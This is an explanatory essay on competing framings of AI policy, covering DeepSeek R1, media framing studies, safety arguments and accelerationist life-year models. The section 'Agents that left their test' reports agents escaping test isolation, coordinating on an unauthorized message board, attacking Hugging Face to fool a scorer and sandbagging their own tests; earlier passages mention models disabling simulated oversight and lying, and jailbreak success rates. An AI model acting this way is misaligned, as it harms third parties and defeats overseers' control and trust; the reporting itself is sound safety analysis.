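# Competing Framings of AI Policy: Acceleration, Great-Power Rivalry and Safety

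## What a policy framing does, and five ways of framing AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) policy is the mix of laws, public spending, trade rules and international agreements that governments use to try to influence how companies build and use AI. Much of the argument concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build them, mostly in the United States and China.

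People who argue about frontier models often agree on the facts but want opposite things from government. A senator who fears that China will get ahead and a researcher who fears that nobody will be able to control the next generation of models can read the same test results and ask for opposing laws, because they had already settled on different problems. Communication scholars call this framing, which means presenting an issue in a way that selects the problem, its cause, the stakes and the remedy.

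The most useful definition here comes from the political communication scholar Robert Entman, who wrote in *Framing* (1993) that to frame is to pick out some aspects of a situation and make them more salient, that is, easier to notice and remember. In Entman's account, a frame can define a problem, name its cause, pass a moral judgment and recommend a remedy. The Cold War frame in American foreign news did all four. It defined a civil war abroad as the problem, named communist rebels as the cause, condemned their actions as atheistic aggression, and recommended US support for the other side. Many frames perform fewer of these functions, and a single sentence can perform several.

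Entman's clearest evidence that wording matters is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to choose between two programs against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. Program A would save 200 people for certain. Program B offered a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. 72% chose A. The psychologists then described the same choice in terms of deaths. Either 400 people would die for certain, or there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22% took the certain option. The expected toll is 400 deaths under every program, so the wording alone lowered the share choosing the certain option by 50 percentage points.

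What a frame omits matters as much as what it emphasizes. Entman observed that news coverage of the American debate before the 1991 Gulf War offered two remedies: war now, or sanctions now with war probably to follow. Negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait was outside the frame, so it got little coverage, few people supported it and politicians faced no pressure over it. Entman also warned that a frame in a text may not influence its readers, because they bring their own beliefs.

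### Two measures and three aims

Two of the terms that dominate AI policy, benchmarks and compute, began as technical measures. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. Compute is the processing power used to train or run AI, often counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer chip. Knowing a model's score or how many chips somebody owns is not in itself a reason to want more of either. Benchmarks and compute become framings when people treat the measure as the goal, so that they see a lower score as the problem itself and a higher score as the remedy.

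With those two added to acceleration, rivalry and safety, there are five framings, and Entman's functions separate them fairly well.

| Framing | Problem | Cause | Judgment | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | Useful AI arrives later than it could | Regulation, excessive caution, closed research | Delay costs more than speed | Remove rules, build faster, release widely |
| Rivalry | Another state may get ahead | The rival's ambition and complacency at home | A world led by the rival would be less safe and less free | Outbuild the rival and deny it what it needs |
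| Benchmark progress | A competitor's scores are catching up | Better methods or more resources elsewhere | The highest score marks the winner | Train and release models that score higher |
| Compute | Too few advanced chips at home, or too many abroad | Limits on chips and power, gaps in trade rules | Processing power is strategic power | Build data centers, restrict chip sales |
| Safety | AI may cause serious harm | Capabilities outrun testing and control | Nobody should impose that risk on the public | Test, add safeguards, slow down if necessary |

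Both measures are weakest in the judgment column. Neither includes a reason why it matters that one model scores four points above another, or that one country has more chips. Anyone who wants a reason has to take it from elsewhere, and in Washington it usually comes from the rivalry framing.

### One model, five readings

On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to work through a problem in written steps before answering. R1 is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download and run its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it processes information. DeepSeek did not release the training data. The company said it had needed two months, less than $6 million and a weakened type of Nvidia chip designed to comply with American export rules (Fortune, 2025). Several experts doubted this. Dario Amodei, who runs the American developer Anthropic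 and so competes with DeepSeek, accepted the $6 million figure but pointed out that it covered the training of one model and none of the research behind it. He also noted in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that Nvidia's share price fell by about 17%.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen framed DeepSeek's model in terms of rivalry when he posted on January 26 that "DeepSeek-R1 is AI's Sputnik moment," as Hetzner (2025) reported in *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is ‘AI’s Sputnik moment’*. The Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, alarmed the United States in 1957. The comparison implies a problem (America has fallen behind), a cause (a determined rival) and a remedy. Rampell (2025), in *Why DeepSeek Is a Gift to the American People*, published by Andreessen's firm, recalled how the shock led to a federal crash program and, by 1969, to men on the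 moon. In this account, the bad news is welcome because it makes the country move faster.

The comparison is poor. The Soviet Union had done something nobody had done before, whereas R1, by Amodei's account, essentially replicated what the American company OpenAI had already done with its o1 model. Malik (2025), in *DeepSeek and the Not-So-Sputnik Moment*, thought the analogy revealed more about "American neuroses" than about DeepSeek.

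Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, disagreed with people who saw DeepSeek's success as a sign that China was overtaking the United States. In a post quoted in ITPro's *Chinese AI firm DeepSeek has Silicon Valley flustered*, he said the correct reading was that "Open source models are surpassing proprietary ones." DeepSeek had built on published work, including Meta's own Llama models, and others could now build on DeepSeek's. This is a version of the acceleration framing, in which secrecy holds progress back. William Falcon, whose company Lightning AI sells tools for open models, said in an interview for Goldman (2025), *DeepSeek just flipped the AI script in favor of open-source*, that the United States would probably be further along if OpenAI had kept publishing its research. Both men had a commercial interest in openness. Goldman also mentioned indications that DeepSeek had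 trained R1 partly on the outputs of o1, which would mean that a closed model deserves some of the credit for R1.

Alexandr Wang is the obvious example of someone who gave the benchmark reading. He was then chief executive of Scale AI, which had just helped to produce a very hard test called Humanity's Last Exam. Wang told CNBC that DeepSeek's model was "roughly on par with the best American models," according to the transcript by GoTranscript, though no model at the time scored above 10% on that test. He also used the rivalry framing, which gave people a reason to care about the result. In the same interview he mentioned his company's full-page newspaper advertisement, which declared that America must win "the AI war."

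Those who looked at compute disagreed about whether American limits on chip sales to China had failed. The Washington think tank CSIS said in *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* that R1 showed "how rapidly Beijing can innovate around U.S. hardware restrictions." Amodei replied that the "performance of DeepSeek does not mean the export controls failed." One of the experts in Transformer's *How to think about DeepSeek* went further and argued that the controls had held the company back, as their designers intended.

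The disagreement depends on how many chips DeepSeek had. Amodei relied on reports, which he could not confirm, of about 50,000 Nvidia chips, perhaps a half to a third of what a major American developer owned. If DeepSeek had that many, it was not short of compute, and its success is not evidence of what happens to a company that is short of it. If DeepSeek managed with very little compute, CSIS has the stronger argument. Amodei added that the model came close to American models seven to ten months older, at a cost roughly in line with the usual yearly fall in costs. Amodei and CSIS ask the same question because they share a framing, but that framing does not settle the answer.

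Amodei also interpreted DeepSeek in terms of safety. Anthropic had tested whether models would produce information about biological weapons that is hard to find online or in textbooks. Amodei told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, that DeepSeek's model "did the worst of basically any model we'd ever tested" and had no blocks at all against producing this information. He did not think the models of the day were dangerous in this way, though he expected later ones might be.

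A competitor ran this test, but the US government later found similar weaknesses. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. It used a common jailbreaking technique, which phrases requests to get around a model's safeguards. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that an updated R1, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

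The same announcement mixes framings. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick summed up the results as "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind," and concluded that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The finding concerns safety and part of the evidence is benchmark scores, but the remedy is to buy American. Someone who used only the safety framing would have asked every developer for better safeguards, including the American developers whose models answered 8% of the malicious requests.

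The grander readings of R1 have held up poorly. A year later, Siegler's *DeepSought* described a Sputnik moment "that sputtered." In August 2026, SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* reported that R1 had seen little economically valuable use, which no score in January 2025 would have revealed. Wang's claim of parity was roughly right at the time, but *How far behind are open models?* estimates that the gap between open-weight and closed models was at its smallest around R1's release. The alarm returned in July 2026 with Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot, as Shen (2026) described in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*. Raschka (2026) calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best closed models, which are American, on December 3, 2026.

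### How often the news presents AI as a contest

Anecdotes like these cannot show how common a framing is. For *Mainframes*, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) tried to measure this by searching more than 4,000 English-language articles from 2012 to 2019, drawn from the news agency Reuters and two American outlets, *Defense One* and *Foreign Affairs*. They looked for what they called the competition frame, meaning any description of AI development as a race between two or more actors, whether in the language of an arms race, a Sputnik moment or a battle for talent. They then sorted each use by whether the writer invoked competition to motivate a change of policy, to explain the state of the world, or to criticize the frame itself.

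Articles most often used the frame to explain, although a growing share used it to motivate or criticize. In the United States, those who used it to motivate came most often from technology companies, the Senate and the Department of Defense, all of which stand to gain money or authority from a race. The number of articles using the frame rose over the period, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015.

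A larger follow-up gave a less comfortable picture. Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021), in *Contending Frames*, annotated 10,000 articles by hand and used them to build keyword searches, which they ran on 7.9 million articles from 325 sources in the United States. An article counted toward the competition frame if a term such as "arms race," "rivalry" or "battle" stood within 20 characters of a mention of AI. They compared this frame with three others:

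| Frame | Uses, 2012–2020 | Share of AI articles in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1,702 | 1.3% |
| World without work | 688 | 0.5% |
| Economic gold rush | 670 | 0.6% |
| Killer robots | 480 | 0.2% |

In 2020, the competition framing appeared about as often as the other three combined. General news outlets seemed to have converged on it, while specialist foreign policy outlets grew more varied. Imbrie and colleagues worried that this convergence could undermine international work on standards and safety testing. Their data can't show whether it did, because they counted only what outlets printed, not what readers or officials did afterwards.

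The headline result rests on fewer than 5% of the 125,567 articles that mentioned AI. The rest contained none of the four frames, and many were plain financial reporting. The competition frame also covers much more than rivalry between states. Three press-release services, PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire, account for 509 of the 1,702 uses, or 30%, and many of those probably concern companies and their markets. Safety had no category of its own. The closest was "killer robots," whose search terms included "existential risk," and by 2020 it was the rarest of the four. The data also stop two years before ChatGPT, so they don't show the present balance.

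### Sorting people by what they predict

Another way to map the debate is by what people expect to happen. In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) reviewed experts' public statements and found three doctrines.

Holders of the dominance doctrine expect the first actor with sufficiently advanced AI to gain overwhelming power. They reason that once AI systems do most AI research themselves (recursive self-improvement), even a small lead will grow until nobody can catch up. The leader can then use that lead to build weapons and defenses that easily neutralize any opponent. Holders of the extinction doctrine largely agree about the pace of progress, but they think nobody will be able to control such a system and expect it to kill or permanently disempower humanity. The replacement doctrine covers everyone who expects AI to take over many human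 tasks without overturning the economic or geopolitical order.

The three doctrines differ mostly on two questions: whether AI will soon far surpass people, and whether its makers will stay in control if it does. They match the five framings only partly. Dominance is the strongest possible premise for the rivalry framing, and extinction is the strongest for safety. Benchmark progress and compute have no matching doctrine, as expected, because they are measures. Acceleration has none either. Its more optimistic supporters fall under replacement, alongside people who fear mass unemployment and want protection from it. Amadori and colleagues concede that the replacement group is the most mixed of the three, and that many experts hedge between doctrines.

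Amodei's statements show why a prediction is not enough to identify a policy. Amadori and colleagues cite him several times for the dominance doctrine, including his essay on DeepSeek, where he suggested that a temporary lead might become a durable one. Yet he told ChinaTalk that he wanted a lead partly for safety, since American developers with a two-year lead might spend six months making their own systems safe.

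## The case for putting safety first

Amodei's idea of using a two-year lead to make AI systems safe depends on the leading companies choosing to spend the time that way. Supporters of the safety framing doubt that companies will do enough of this without outside pressure. Their argument has four steps:

1. AI systems may cause severe harm, either because people misuse them or because nobody can control them.
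2. The companies that build these systems do not bear the full cost of the harm.
3. Competition rewards companies that spend less time and money on safeguards.
4. Governments or other outsiders therefore have to set rules and enforce them.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence for the first three steps, considering only evidence published before December 2025. More than 100 experts contributed, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organizations. The report makes no policy recommendations, so the fourth step does not come from it.

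Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. In one competition, an AI agent (a system that acts with little human oversight) found 77% of the vulnerabilities in the real software used. Criminals and government-linked groups already use AI in cyberattacks, though nobody knows whether attackers or defenders will benefit more from AI.

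Bengio and colleagues use the term "loss of control" for situations in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, the systems need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and access to something important. In laboratory tests, models had disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. But they usually failed in basic ways or researchers caught them, and the experts judged that existing systems could not cause a real loss of control. Some of the experts thought human extinction plausible in the future, while others thought the necessary capabilities would never arrive.

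The second step is the ordinary economic point that companies don't always pay for the harm they cause. Someone whose face appears in a fake intimate image suffers a harm that the developer doesn't pay for. Courts could in principle make the developer pay, but it is often hard to trace a harm to a particular design choice, and several companies may share responsibility for one product.

The argument about competition has the least evidence behind it. A company that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival, which gives it an incentive to test less, and governments face a similar incentive. This does not prove that companies act on it. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated documents describing how they would manage severe risks, mostly without any law requiring it, but there is little evidence about how well these promises work.

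Even if the first three steps hold, the fourth follows only if somebody can write rules that prevent more harm than they cause. People who want safety first disagree about this more than about anything else, and fall into roughly three groups.

### Catastrophes, present harms and normal technology

Supporters of the first version care most about rare events that could kill very large numbers of people. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares frontier models to airplanes, which regulators can ground. He wants qualified outsiders to test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block models that fail. He went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) and called for pacing. He runs Anthropic, which these rules would govern and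 which says it will put substantial money behind its legislative proposal.

The second version starts from harms that people already suffer, such as discrimination, fraud and lost work. Its supporters have reason to complain about the international review, which narrowed its scope in 2026 and dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. The review does cover jobs. By one estimate, AI could affect tasks in about 60% of jobs in advanced economies. Studies in the United States and Denmark found no effect on overall employment, but several others found falling employment among early-career workers in the most exposed occupations. Present harms have victims who can testify, so it's easier to write rules about them. These rules also need to cover existing systems, because a pause in training new models doesn't help people those systems have already treated unfairly.

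The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out a third version in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, and think the bigger dangers are inequality, job losses, surveillance and the concentration of power. Both contributed to the international review, Narayanan as a senior adviser and Kapoor as a writer, so they know the same evidence as the people they disagree with.

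Narayanan and Kapoor accept much of the four-step argument. Meatpackers, steamboat operators and mining companies once competed by neglecting safety, because other people bore the consequences of accidents. Regulation ended those races by making the companies bear them. They also point out that caution can help a company compete. Waymo, which had a reputation for careful deployment, overtook Cruise in self-driving cars, partly because Cruise lost its license.

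*AI as Normal Technology* rejects nonproliferation, its term for policies that limit who can have powerful AI, such as licenses to build models, export controls and bans on open-weight releases. It argues that such limits are unenforceable, because the knowledge is already widespread, and dangerous, because a few companies would end up with most of the power. It instead favors resilience, which means preparing society to absorb shocks. Against AI-written phishing emails, for example, it recommends better email filters and staff training, because a model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the context to determine what the email is for. The later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* extends the same approach from catastrophes to more diffuse harms.

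The three versions lead to different priorities:

| Measure | Catastrophic risk | Present harms | Normal technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Study weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control | Study effects on rights, jobs and particular groups | Study how people actually use AI |
| Testing before release | Require it, and block models that fail | Test for bias and errors in each use | Useful, but tests cannot foresee most harms |
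| Audits | Inspect developers' models and security | Inspect systems already in use | Leave them mainly to each sector's regulator |
| Incident reporting | Require prompt reports of severe failures | Include harms to individuals | Require reports of harmful events |
| Liability | Weak, because no company could pay for a catastrophe | Central, because victims need compensation | Helpful, but may discourage useful products |
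| Pauses | Slow down if safeguards fall behind | Slow deployment where workers need time to adapt | Oppose limits on development |

Incident reporting is the one measure that all three support with few reservations. In 2026 it also became the most urgent.

### Agents that left their test

In July 2026 OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking problems. OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do, and had tried to cut the agents off from the internet and from one another. The agents got around both barriers and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

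Two researchers from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research investigated the agents' behavior. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

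Some of the problems may have had no solution. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. The agents soon found a way to produce the answers without solving the problems. Judging by their reasoning logs, they expected an automated scorer to reject such answers and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool it, a stranger motive than early news reports suggested. OpenAI's scorer did not check for such answers, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

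Wijk and colleagues also found that agents recognized the attack as unethical and outside their task. During the main phase, over 90% of the agents active on the message board joined in anyway. Some sabotaged their own chances on the test to gather information for the group.

OpenAI staff had seen an agent using an earlier message board in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not grasp its significance. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16. A day later OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected its data. On July 20 OpenAI found that its own agents were responsible (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

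The incident caused real but modest harm. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reports that the agents reached five customer datasets, internal credentials and one database, among other things. Hugging Face found no sign that it had shipped altered software. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data, but it delayed some of its training. Amodei, who competes with OpenAI and had an incentive to make the incident sound serious, said that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal.

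The investigation has limits. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at a single week. They did not examine how OpenAI had investigated the incident or what it planned to change. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their account, but the researchers took no payment and wrote that they had noted any removal important to their conclusions.

The incident is strong evidence for part of the first step. In February, Bengio and colleagues had described agents as unable to work on their own for long periods, and five months later hundreds of agents kept up an attack for days. The agents could evade oversight and tended to do so. But OpenAI could still stop them once it knew, so this was not a loss of control in Bengio and colleagues' sense. The incident is also a very clear example of the second step, because Hugging Face was harmed by a test it had never agreed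 to. It is much weaker evidence about competition, because monitoring can fail for many reasons besides a rush to beat rivals.

It was not an isolated case. In September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and a new internal process for reporting problems (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). By September 26 it had warned more than 100 organizations about "misaligned agent activity," according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). Four more incidents disclosed in October involved financial, medical and government data. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated two of them "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months later. Anthropic has had similar, less severe cases, and METR has documented dozens across all the major companies,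 according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, quotes an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behavior. These episodes were not necessarily attacks, or even harmful.

These figures can't show which company is safest. OpenAI has the longest public list partly because it publishes one, and a developer that looked for no problems and disclosed none would appear to have a perfect record. This is a good reason to make reporting compulsory, with the same definitions for everyone. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Helen Toner, who directs CSET, wanted far more detail about the July attack "so we can learn from it rather than blowing past it."

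### Who gains from the rules

Many critics suspect that AI companies warn about AI because the warnings are good for business. A crude version of this suspicion treats the danger itself as advertising. Days after OpenAI took responsibility for the July attack, Willison (2026), in *The first known runaway AI agent*, linked to a commentary that raised the possibility of "a very bad marketing stunt." A speaker in Tech Policy Press' *How the OpenAI Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI* answered that no lab would want such an incident. That seems right, since the victim disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew it was responsible, and OpenAI then had to admit that its monitoring had failed.

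Regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage, is a more serious worry. For instance, large companies might support rules so expensive that only they can comply. Amodei acknowledges that people accuse Anthropic of this, and the accusation is plausible even if he is sincere. Mandatory testing would cost less for a company that already employs many safety researchers than for a rival that has to hire them, and a power to block releases would be hardest on developers of open-weight models, who cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it.

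Supporters of safety rules usually reply that a compute threshold exempts small companies. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so anyone who can afford that can probably afford to test it. A start-up that adapts somebody else's model would face little burden. This addresses the worry about start-ups but not the one about open-weight developers, some of whom train very large models.

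It makes more sense to judge each measure by whom it burdens. The objection is strong against licenses and bans on open-weight releases, which protect established companies from competition. Incident reporting and liability mostly burden the companies with the most powerful models and the most users, so they seem unlikely to shut out rivals. Opponents of regulation have interests too. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that critics of an AI safety bill California debated in 2024 included self-interested companies as well as scholars who thought the state was exceeding its authority.

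### Whether the risks are speculative

Narayanan and Kapoor call a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, meaning AI that acts against its developer's or user's intentions, a speculative risk, by which they mean one that may turn out to be zero. For example, when astronomers gave an asteroid a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, the true chance was either zero or 100%, and better measurements could settle which. They also argue that governments should not restrict people's freedom based on estimates of AI risk, because these estimates vary enormously and have no track record of similar events behind them.

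The events of 2026 weaken this position without refuting it. They showed that agents will sometimes attack a third party without being told to, but it is still speculative that agents could carry out an attack nobody could reverse. Amodei worries that a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months, but he is an interested party. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last.

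The incident at OpenAI did more to weaken another of Narayanan and Kapoor's reasons for confidence, which was that organizations would give an AI system important responsibilities only after it had behaved well in less critical settings. The harm happened during the test, before anybody had given the agents any responsibility. But the agents exploited ordinary security lapses as well as unknown flaws, and Narayanan and Kapoor recommend better security. *AI is Not Normal Technology* rejects their view of the technology but says their policies may be right, since slowing down could leave defenders weaker than attackers.

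Governments that wait for certainty may leave people unprotected, but if they act early they may lock in useless or harmful rules. Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma. Some measures avoid most of it. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves recommend transparency requirements, early warning systems and whistleblower protections, because these help whether or not the worst fears come true.

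### Rules that age badly

The last objection comes partly from within the safety camp. Amodei concedes that regulators often lack the information they need, and that the effects of a technology can be hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily. He says Anthropic therefore favored transparency laws at first, because a detailed law written in 2023 or 2024 might have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. He now thinks the dangers are clear enough to justify binding tests.

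His own proposal shows how hard this is. It applies to models above a compute threshold, and Bengio and colleagues warn that such thresholds may be losing their value. Developers increasingly improve a model by letting it do more processing when it answers, which a threshold based on training compute would miss. If lawmakers fix the number in a statute, changing it may take years, while the best models improve from month to month. They could let a regulator revise it instead, but that gives the regulator more discretion and the companies more to lobby about.

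A duty to report incidents should last longer, since it does not require anyone to guess which model will fail. Liability has the same advantage, though it pays out only after somebody has been harmed and can prove who was responsible. Testing before release is the hardest of these measures to write into law and the only one that could stop a dangerous model from reaching the public. It would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, which began inside a test, so the rules would also have to cover how companies contain and monitor models before release.

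## The case for acceleration

Testing an AI model before release takes time, and supporters of acceleration think people die in the meantime. They also argue that governments are bad at steering technology, that past panics about new inventions proved wrong, and that nobody can stop progress.

### From Nick Land to Silicon Valley

The British philosopher Nick Land has written since the 1990s about capitalism and technology as a single, self-reinforcing process that escapes human control. He did not expect this process to be good for people, but his admirers in Silicon Valley mostly do.

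In May 2022, someone using the name Beff Jezos announced "effective accelerationism," or e/acc, on Twitter, as The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* recounts. The term is a mocking reference to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and includes many people who fear advanced AI. "We decided to troll them a bit," Beff explained in *Twitter Spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), a conversation with the investor Marc Andreessen. According to Wikipedia's *Effective accelerationism*, Forbes later identified Beff as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google.

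Andreessen (2023) gave the idea a much larger audience with *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. He borrowed Land's phrase "techno-capital machine" for the combination of markets and technology, but insisted that the machine "works for us." He also listed enemies, including "existential risk" and "trust and safety." 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder* described this as an attack on a straw man. Andreessen is not neutral, since his firm invests in AI companies and spends money on elections. The firm reissued a podcast about the manifesto in January 2026.

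By 2026 few people in power called themselves accelerationists, but many argued like them. *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism* (Hyams, 2026) describes the view as an article of faith among leaders of the AI industry and in the Trump administration. Hyams thinks their claim that delay is murder loses votes, so they now warn about China instead. He opposes accelerationism and sits on the board of a political group that campaigns for AI rules, and his description is too simple. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief AI adviser, opposes government approval of new models but told Anthropic and OpenAI in September to slow down. The writer Venkatesh Rao describes his argument for pacing as accelerationist.

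### What a year of delay costs

Andreessen writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that allowing deaths AI could have prevented is "a form of murder." One participant in the online discussion *What is up with e/acc* compares how accelerationists see people who want to slow AI to how most people would see somebody who wanted to delay penicillin. On this view, a rogue AI is so unlikely that AI would save far more lives than it might end.

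Whether delaying advanced AI would lose more lives than it saves depends on how many deaths AI would prevent and how much the delay would reduce the risk of human extinction. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, out of a world population of 8.2 billion. If advanced AI would prevent a share *f* of those deaths, a year's delay would lose 62 million × *f* lives. If a year of extra safety work would lower the chance of extinction by *p*, it would save 8.2 billion × *p* lives on average. The two are equal when *p* is about 0.76 percentage points × *f*. New treatments take years to reach patients, but this makes little difference because a year's delay pushes back every later treatment as well.

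Counting lives favors speed, because most people who die in a given year are old, while extinction would kill everybody. If each person AI saved lived another 10 years, and extinction cost the average person 40, the break-even point would fall to a quarter of its former level:

| Share of deaths AI would prevent | Lives lost to a year's delay | Break-even cut in extinction risk, by lives | Break-even cut, by years of life |
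|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 62 million | 0.76 points | 0.19 points |
| 50% | 31 million | 0.38 points | 0.09 points |
| 10% | 6.2 million | 0.08 points | 0.02 points |

Whether delay passes this test depends on how dangerous AI is and how fast safety work progresses. If the risk of extinction is 10% and a year of work removes a tenth of it, the risk falls by one percentage point, and waiting saves more lives than it loses even if AI would have prevented every death on Earth that year. If the risk is 1%, the same work removes only 0.1 points, and waiting saves more lives only if AI would prevent less than about 13% of deaths. People who think the risk is one in a million can reject any delay. Counting deaths therefore isn't enough to settle the argument, and nobody has a good estimate of *f*.

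The calculation also assumes that slowing down frontier models would slow down medicine equally. It might not, because scientists could keep using existing models and specialized tools while developers held back the next general model.

### Surgery or Russian roulette

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a careful case that waiting to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is dangerous. He compares building it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, whereas critics often compare it to Russian roulette.

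He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. With superintelligence, medicine might give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the chance that AI kills everyone is *x*, building it immediately raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below 97%. If AI added only 20 years, for a total of 60, the limit would be 33%.

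A higher life expectancy does not show that anybody should take the bet. As Bostrom points out, few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. Nor is the choice between now and never. His next model therefore asks how long to wait if safety work steadily reduces the risk. The best delay is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

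where *p*₀ is the risk today, *r* the rate at which safety work reduces it, *m*₀ the present yearly death rate and *m*₁ the death rate after AI succeeds. When the formula gives a negative number, the best delay is zero. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months. Long delays make sense only when the risk is high and safety work is neither very fast nor very slow. If it's very fast, the job is soon done, and if it's very slow, waiting achieves little.

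This result depends heavily on Bostrom's simplifying assumption that 2.5% of people die every year, which he uses to get 40 years of remaining life. The actual share is 0.76%, less than a third of that, so his model overstates how many people would die during a delay of a few years. With the actual rate, the same formula gives a delay of about 11 years instead of eight months. The right answer is probably somewhat below 11 years, because the death rate among people alive today will rise as they age, but it is much closer to 11 years than to eight months.

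In Bostrom's later models, people who care less about the distant future should usually wait longer, because they give less weight to centuries of extra life. People who are old, sick or poor have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose. Safety researchers may learn most once they can study the finished system, so a short pause just before deployment may improve safety more than the same pause years earlier. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." He warns that a badly designed pause could move the work to less careful countries, or let chips and methods accumulate until progress resumes in a dangerous leap.

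Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerationism, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says he is not recommending any policy. In a LessWrong discussion of the same title, one reader predicted that people would quote the paper to suggest vaguely that acceleration is desirable. The reply was that the paper's moral standard, which counts only people who already exist, is not the one Bostrom would endorse all things considered.

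### How much risk is wealth worth?

AI could also make people richer. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) asks how much risk of extinction a society should accept for that. Jones, a Stanford economist, supposes that AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of extinction for each year of use. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what the average person consumes in a year. That multiple rises as people get richer, because another television matters less and staying alive matters more. In Jones's model, society should stop using the AI when the multiple reaches 10, which is the growth rate divided by the risk.

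How soon that happens depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks as people get richer, which economists measure with a number called γ (gamma). If γ is 1, doubling someone's income always adds the same amount of well-being, and society should run the AI for 40 years. People would then be 55 times richer, if they survived a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, society should stop after four and a half years, when people would be 57% richer and would have taken a 4% risk of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the stopping point is 5, which Americans have already passed, so they should never switch the AI on.

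Jones then treats the danger as a single gamble and lets AI improve health as well. The table gives the largest risk of extinction worth accepting if AI raises growth from 2% to 10% a year:

| Value of γ | Growth only | Growth, and AI halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

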